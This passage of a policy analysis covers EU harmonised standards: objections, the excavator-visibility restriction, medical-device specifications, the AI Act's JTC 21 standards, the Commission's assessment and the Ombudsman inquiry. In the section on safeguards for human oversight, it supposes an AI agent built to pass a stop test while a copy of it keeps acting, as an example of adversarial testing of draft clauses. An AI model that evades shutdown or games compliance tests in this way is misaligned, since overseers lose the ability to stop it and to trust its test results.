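Objections are also slow. The European Commission reported in 2022 that the average objection took 1,084 days, or about three years, over roughly the first half of that period. If the standard is already cited, companies can keep relying on it while the objection is pending. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) acknowledges that the system is considered "too long, cumbersome and inefficient".

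The European Commission refuses standards before citation far more often. Of the 1,009 new harmonised standards, amendments and corrections it received from 2018 to 2020, it had cited 576 by December 2021 and not accepted 371. These figures don't show how many of the 371 were too lenient rather than badly drafted or poorly matched to the law.

### What an excavator driver can see

A case about earth-moving machinery shows what a restriction can achieve. The European standard for these machines, EN 474-1, relied on ISO 5006, an international test of the driver's view. Part of the test checked whether the driver could see an object one metre from the machine and 1.5 metres tall, which is taller than a crouching worker.

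One person sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal accidents in Germany involving machines designed to a particular standard. The European Commission examined the standard with representatives of the member states and concluded, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015), that drivers of such machines couldn't see well enough to avoid risks to themselves or others. It kept the standard's citation but added a warning that clause 5.8.1, on visibility, no longer gave a presumption of conformity.

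CECE's *What to do with the restriction of harmonised standard EN 474-1* (2016), a position paper by the manufacturers' association, calls this a formal objection. Strictly, the decision was made under Article 10 of the machinery directive, an older procedure than Article 11 of the 2012 regulation, and the case isn't among the 43 notices. But Article 11 allows the same kind of restriction. CECE also stresses that the authorities that inspect machines didn't initiate the restriction, and none of them had acted against earth-moving machinery over visibility. The petitions are therefore the only known trigger.

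The warning took effect on 28 January 2015, and from then on manufacturers had to show directly that visibility from their machines met the legal requirements. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Earth Moving Machinery* (2015) that manufacturers give buyers a map of each machine's blind spots, measured with an object 1.2 metres tall to represent a crouching person. National authorities proposed reducing the test object's height to one metre where necessary and banning arrangements in which the driver looks into one mirror to see another.

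Thierbach (2014), in *Earthmoving machinery*, reports an agreement to prepare an interim amendment to ISO 5006 in response to the authorities' proposal. The standards bodies also decided to revise the relevant standards ahead of schedule, according to *Earthmoving machinery*, a page by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. By March 2016, according to CECE, a draft of ISO 5006 took the authorities' recommendations into account.

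The repair was incomplete. A restriction removes the legal benefit of a bad clause, but a committee still has to write a better one. Machines already on the market also kept their presumption of conformity. Seven years later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) kept the visibility restriction for a newer edition, though only for hydraulic excavators. It also added a second restriction because the couplers that attach tools had no active warning for a driver who attached one incorrectly. In October 2025 the manufacturers complained that the EU's assessment procedure was delaying an amendment meant to resolve safety problems in the EN 474 series (CECE (2025)).

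### Common specifications for medical devices

Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulations, the Commission may also adopt its own requirements, called common specifications, where harmonised standards don't exist or aren't sufficient, or where it needs to address a public health concern. A manufacturer must follow them unless it can justify that its own solution is at least as safe and effective.

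The specifications for HIV tests show how exact such rules can be. A laboratory test for screening blood must detect the virus or antibodies in every one of at least 400 samples from people with HIV-1, the more common type, and 100 from people with HIV-2. It must also give the correct result for at least 99.5% of 5,000 uninfected donors, which allows at most 25 false positives.

Early coronavirus tests did not have to meet a binding performance threshold. Germany's Paul Ehrlich Institute examined 122 rapid tests that already had a CE mark, usually based on the manufacturer's own assessment. It required each test to detect at least 75% of samples with a high viral load, and 26 failed. In 2022 the Commission adopted common specifications that cover coronavirus tests. The German results show that a numerical threshold can catch products that self-assessment lets through, but they don't measure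 the effect of the 2022 specifications.

Regulators can be late as well. The 2017 law was also meant to cover products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers, but its new safety rules didn't apply to them until specifications from the Commission took effect. The Commission was due to adopt those specifications by May 2021 and did so in December 2022.

The AI Act includes a similar power. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed common specifications for many other product laws, and its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanies the proposal. But officials can also adopt weak rules, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI shows that companies can influence a text that someone else drafts.

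### Which safeguards suit human oversight

| Safeguard | Changed a text or its legal effect? | Needs a measurable property? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on an interest's votes | No clear case | No |
| Open archive with affiliations | Probably helped with TLS 1.3, but only improved the record for copy protection and Dual_EC_DRBG | No |
| Public contest | Yes, it eliminated weak ciphers | Yes |
| Formal objection or restriction | Yes, on excavator visibility | Not in law, but it helps to prove the fault |
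| Common specifications | Yes, on HIV tests | Not in law, but they are easiest to enforce with one |

Public contests work for encryption because a successful attack is easy to recognise: it recovers the key, and others can repeat it. There is no similar test for the word "effectively" in Article 14, so public contests are among the hardest safeguards to apply to human oversight, even though they have the best record.

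A standards body could borrow part of the method, though. It could publish a draft clause and invite people to build a system that meets the clause's wording but defeats its purpose. For interruptibility, an entrant might submit an agent that passes the stop test while a copy of it keeps sending emails. That result would be as clear as a broken cipher and easy to check. For human oversight, an entrant might submit a hiring tool that conforms to the clause even though its reviewers miss most of its errors. Checking that would take an expensive experiment with real reviewers.

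A formal objection to an oversight standard would also be hard to prove. The deaths on German building sites were visible, and investigators could measure what a driver saw, but when a recruiter fails to correct a bad ranking, usually nobody notices. A government that wanted to object would need records from many employers of what reviewers saw and changed. If the logging standard lets providers leave that information out, the evidence against a weak oversight standard may never exist.

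Named affiliations and open archives require no measurement, and JTC 21 could adopt them for oversight, interruptibility and logging. They wouldn't stop a company with enough allies, as the vote on copy protection showed. But they would let a government considering an objection see which alternatives the working group had rejected and who had argued against them.

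## Checks on the EU's AI standards

A company that steered JTC 21 towards a weak standard would gain little if someone outside the committee then corrected the standard. The European Commission is best placed to make that correction, because a standard brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

### Officials who attend without a vote

The Commission first influences a standard through the standardisation request, which sets out what the standard must cover. CEN and CENELEC must then report every six months on their progress, including how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

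Seven officials follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Five come from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. They explain the Act to the experts, comment on drafts and try to catch problems early. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards, it often discovered such problems only after the drafters had finished.

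In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its Joint Research Centre (JRC) reviewed every draft AI standard. They criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It is unclear from the Commission's summary whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed, and which drafts had the worst faults. The drafters later gave logging, transparency and human oversight a separate part each. This may have been a response to the criticism of structure, though it came about a year afterwards.

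The Commission will also use its own staff, with help from the JRC, for the final assessment of the AI standards. Staff who have followed the drafting for years should know which clauses are weak. But the unit that advises the drafters also helps judge their work, and an official who raised no objection to a clause for two years may find it awkward to reject it at the end.

Time pressure also gives the Commission a reason to accept a mediocre standard, even though it could cite the standard with a restriction on a weak clause. It has urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, and refusing a finished standard would add to them. If the logging standard comes out on 30 May 2027, as currently planned, and the Commission refuses it three months later, JTC 21 would have about three months to fix the text before the rules for hiring tools apply.

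### The assessment checklist

For the final assessment, officials will use the checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which they also used in the February 2025 review. The table applies four of the checklist's criteria to clauses on oversight and logging. Two of these clauses are hypothetical.

| Criterion | Clause it could catch | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices | The logging draft lets the provider determine the level of traceability | A standard for all sectors has to leave some choices open |
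| Reproducible tests that verify compliance objectively | A test for automation bias in which the provider picks the cases | Different reviewers will get different results |
| No interpretation or unsuitable repetition of the law | The note in the logging draft that defines a "sufficient" account under Article 12 | Any useful detail about a word like "effectively" interprets it |
| Requirements on the product, not on a company's competence or resources | A rule that employers must give reviewers enough time | Oversight depends on people as well as software |

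If officials take the criterion on tests seriously, they should reject an oversight standard that lets each provider design an easy test for itself. Rejecting it would correct one of the most likely weaknesses in prEN 18229-3.

Two other criteria could weaken the oversight standard. To avoid interpreting the law, drafters may repeat the word "effectively" and let the provider decide what it means. An assessor might also reject a clause requiring four minutes of a recruiter's time for each application, because it concerns the employer's resources rather than the product. A tested maximum workload in the provider's instructions for use would avoid that problem.

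The Commission seems to apply the checklist flexibly. EN 18286 mostly covers how a company manages itself rather than a product's properties, but the Commission still cited it because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system.

Even a strict assessor can only compare a standard with the law and the standardisation request. The Commission could refuse a clause on stopping an AI system if it fell short of Article 14, but not just because engineers know how to build a faster stop.

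### Why ISO/IEC 42001 failed

The clearest case of a check that worked is the European Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. The Commission said that the standard and the Act have fundamentally different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different objectives.

In a hypothetical case, a hiring tool unfairly rejects some applicants, and the resulting complaints cost its provider €20,000 a year. Fixing the fault would cost €150,000, and the provider plans to sell the tool for another five years. If risk means a threat to the provider's own aims, leaving the fault alone is cheaper, because five years of complaints will cost only €100,000. Under the AI Act, the risk is the harm to the applicants, which the provider can't offset with its savings.

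ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to consider the effects of their AI on individuals and society, but each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A provider could therefore conform to the standard whether or not it fixed the fault in the tool.

Large companies reportedly pushed for the international standard, but the Commission insisted on a new text, which became EN 18286.

The mismatch between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act was easier to spot than a weak clause on oversight would be. The standard was already published, so officials could compare the whole text with the Act before JTC 21 had finished its own. The mismatch was also in the standard's basic purpose, not in a subordinate clause. The refusal disproves the claim that nobody corrects the committees, but it is weaker evidence that the Commission would notice a few words that let a provider run its own easy test.

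### Common specifications under Article 41

If a standard is missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write common specifications for high-risk systems itself, but only if two conditions hold. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

The first is that a standardisation request has failed in one of four ways:

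- No standards body accepted it.
- The standards are late.
- The standards don't comply with the request.
- The standards don't sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights.

The second condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the relevant requirements, and that no such reference is likely within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies and civil society, and submit the text to a committee of member states. A provider that doesn't follow the specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

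CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, so the first condition was easy to meet. The second is harder to meet because the Commission can expect to cite standards on oversight and logging once the committee finishes them. If the Commission cites a weak standard on human oversight, a reference then exists, and the Commission would apparently have to withdraw or restrict it before adopting specifications on the same point. A bad clause is therefore much easier to stop before the standard is cited.

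In February 2026 the European Commission had no plan to adopt common specifications under Article 41. It said that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and societal groups, and that it wanted to support JTC 21's work. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance could help providers understand Article 14, but it would not bring a presumption of conformity.

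It is reasonable for the Commission to wait while JTC 21 is still working, because two sets of rules on the same subject would waste effort and confuse providers. The Commission may also face a copyright problem if it wants to borrow from existing standards. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes this issue as unresolved.

The Commission could threaten to refuse a standard more convincingly if it had a replacement ready. It could prepare a short text on one or two points, such as how far a stop function must reach and what a hiring system's log must contain. This would take a few officials some months, and the text would not be needed if JTC 21 produced good clauses. But if the clauses were weak, the Commission wouldn't have to choose between a weak standard and none.

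### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to get the Commission to open up the process. It sent a legal paper arguing that standardisation must respect the EU's rule-of-law principles. On the same day, it asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one of JTC 21's working groups.

On 16 July 2025, before it had an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

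The Commission answered the request for documents on 28 August. It said that its digital department didn't receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Some of its officials can open JTC 21's files by logging in to the standards bodies' platform, but the EU's rules on public access cover only documents that an institution holds. On the Commission's reading, its officials can therefore monitor the committee without giving the public a right to see the same files.

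Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions on the Commission's monitoring, the openness of the process and the balance of interests. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's rulings. She also asked to inspect the results of the Commission's interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

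The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after her deadline. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the finished standards, but said the standards bodies were responsible for the drafting and technical content.

On 30 April, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to include more groups, but she was less satisfied on transparency. Her letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), asked for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted to know whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

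In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gives standards a "meaningful substantive review" before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She also suggested how the Commission could use the means at its disposal to encourage more transparent procedures, though it is not legally obliged to follow her suggestions. Two days later, her office published a news item headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

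The finding about substantive review deserves some weight because Anjinho had asked for the internal reviews, which the public can't read, and later called the documents the Commission provided comprehensive. But an ombudsman judges whether an institution behaved properly, not whether a test for automation bias is strict enough. When Anjinho decided the case, the Commission had cited only one AI standard, and that standard gives no presumption of conformity on oversight or logging.

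### Should minutes and affiliations be public?

The argument for publication starts from two points the Commission accepts, that cited standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to read them. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that people must also be able to find out who wrote the standard and how.

The European Commission rejects this last step. It argues that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so a draft is not yet law, and the minutes of a meeting about the draft never become law. It therefore concludes that the 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards does not apply to drafts or minutes. It also concludes that it must protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

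That reading of the ruling is sound, but as the European Ombudsman pointed out, the Court took no position on whether an overriding public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. The public can have a right to see documents that aren't law. In 2013, in *Access Info Europe*, the Court of Justice held that the Council had to reveal which governments had proposed which changes to a draft EU regulation.

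The comparison is imperfect, because EU law requires particular openness from legislators, and CEN and CENELEC are private associations. But the reason for openness applies to them too. A citizen who wants to judge an amendment to the clause on stopping an AI system needs to know whether it came from a trade union or from a company that sells such systems.

Commercial harm is a plausible reason to withhold a nearly finished draft, since some people would read it instead of buying the standard, but few would use the minutes as a substitute. A better objection to publishing minutes is that experts may be less willing to compromise, or to explain how their products fail, if competitors and journalists can read what they said. The Internet Engineering Task Force works in the open despite this risk, but its participants know when they join that their discussions will be public.

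Publishing affiliations doesn't raise that problem, so the case for it is stronger. For minutes, CEN and CENELEC could wait until the Commission cites the standard, then release the main proposals, the organisations behind them and why the group accepted or rejected each. Experts could still negotiate in private, and a government considering a formal objection could consult the record.

### Would conflict-of-interest rules exclude the experts?

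Corporate Europe Observatory wants standards bodies to follow rules similar to those for the European Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. The Commission replied that members of these groups must declare they have no conflict of interest. AI providers couldn't make that declaration about AI standards, so JTC 21 would lose the technical expertise it needs.

The Commission is right that JTC 21 needs engineers from AI companies, but its description of the rules is incomplete. Its 2016 decision on expert groups applies the conflict-of-interest rules to individuals it appoints in a personal capacity, who must act independently. Companies and trade associations can also be members and openly represent their own interests if they join the EU's register of lobbyists. A public website lists each group's members.

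Under similar rules, a Microsoft engineer could stay in JTC 21 as Microsoft's representative, but a consultant who presented herself as independent would have to disclose that Microsoft was paying her. None of the complaint's four demands would have excluded anyone for having an interest, although the Ombudsman's question to the Commission mentioned conflicts of interest.

Rules on balanced membership would be harder to transfer to JTC 21. The Commission chooses the members of an expert group and can look for a better mix, but standards organisations from 34 countries appoint the experts in JTC 21, and no single organisation controls the overall mix.

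The Commission also said that someone would have to assess how disclosure might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. That model depends largely on sales of standards, which a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce.

### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

On 6 October 2026, less than eight months after that reply, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would require much of this disclosure. According to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, standards bodies would have to publish a list of all stakeholders who take part in developing each standard.

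Such a list could settle the dispute over how many of JTC 21's experts come from business. It would be less useful for finding out who shaped a clause, because it would show who took part but not who proposed what. It would also need a rule that consultants name their clients.

Article 5 of the current regulation only requires the European standards bodies to "encourage and facilitate" stakeholder participation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would strengthen the duties of both European and national bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The duties on national bodies could matter most for AI, since large companies gain much of their influence by joining several national committees. The proposal would also create free online collections of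 standards developed under EU law.

Other parts of the proposal are mainly about speed. They set clearer deadlines and would let companies use interim documents to help show conformity before a full standard is ready. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) reports that a Commission official at a hearing in March described the revision as a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the EU's plan to strengthen its economy. According to The Brussels Times, a new expert centre would give the Commission's work on standards "strategic steering".

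The Commission could also send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Greek analysis supports this proposal because many important software standards come from bodies with open procedures. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, also supports it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. For AI, the effect would depend on which organisations the Commission chose. A body with public archives would make influence easier to trace than it is in JTC 21. But several developers of advanced AI prefer newer industry groups to the traditional committees, and choosing one of those groups could give these developers a more direct route into EU standards.

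In a statement on EUbusiness's *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) page, the small-business groups SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation object that the proposal seems to limit the EU-funded stakeholder organisations to standards that the Commission has requested. They also want funding for experts in international committees, and worry that free access to standards will use up money that now helps small firms take part. Like the Greek organisation, they would allow common specifications only as a strict last resort, while the Commission calls such specifications a "targeted fallback measure".

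Industry, consumer groups and the standards bodies had set out their positions before the proposal. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers' federations, wanted to keep consensus-based drafting while making it faster and more inclusive. According to their *European Product Act* page, CEN and CENELEC supported the Commission's plan to revise the regulation alongside the EU's general rules on products and market surveillance.

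ANEC, the EU-funded organisation for consumers, wants a permanent team of experts from several disciplines inside the Commission to replace the outside consultants who assess most standards. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* also reports ANEC's warning that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. Such a team would be well suited to assessing standards on human oversight, because judging a test of automation bias takes psychologists as well as engineers and lawyers.

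The consumer organisation BEUC had the most radical idea. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that standards should never define fundamental rights or ethical values, and that laws should be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. Legislators would then have to decide more of what "effectively" means in Article 14 of the AI Act. That would be slow, and a law is harder to update than a standard. But it would be manageable for a few important uses, as the Act's list of what biometric systems must log suggests.

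As of early December 2026, the proposal was before the European Parliament and the Council, and the small-business groups were still lobbying for changes. In a joint paper on 3 December, they called for stronger representation of small firms (SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026)). EU legislation often takes more than a year to negotiate, so a duty to publish who took part would probably come too late for the first editions of the standards on oversight and logging.

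The Commission may be able to act sooner through its current request for the AI standards, which expires on 28 February 2027 and already requires CEN and CENELEC to report on who takes part. If the Commission extends or replaces the request, it could ask them to publish the number of experts from each company and the names of consultants' clients. They could refuse, but they would then have to explain why to the Commission, which decides whether to cite their standards.
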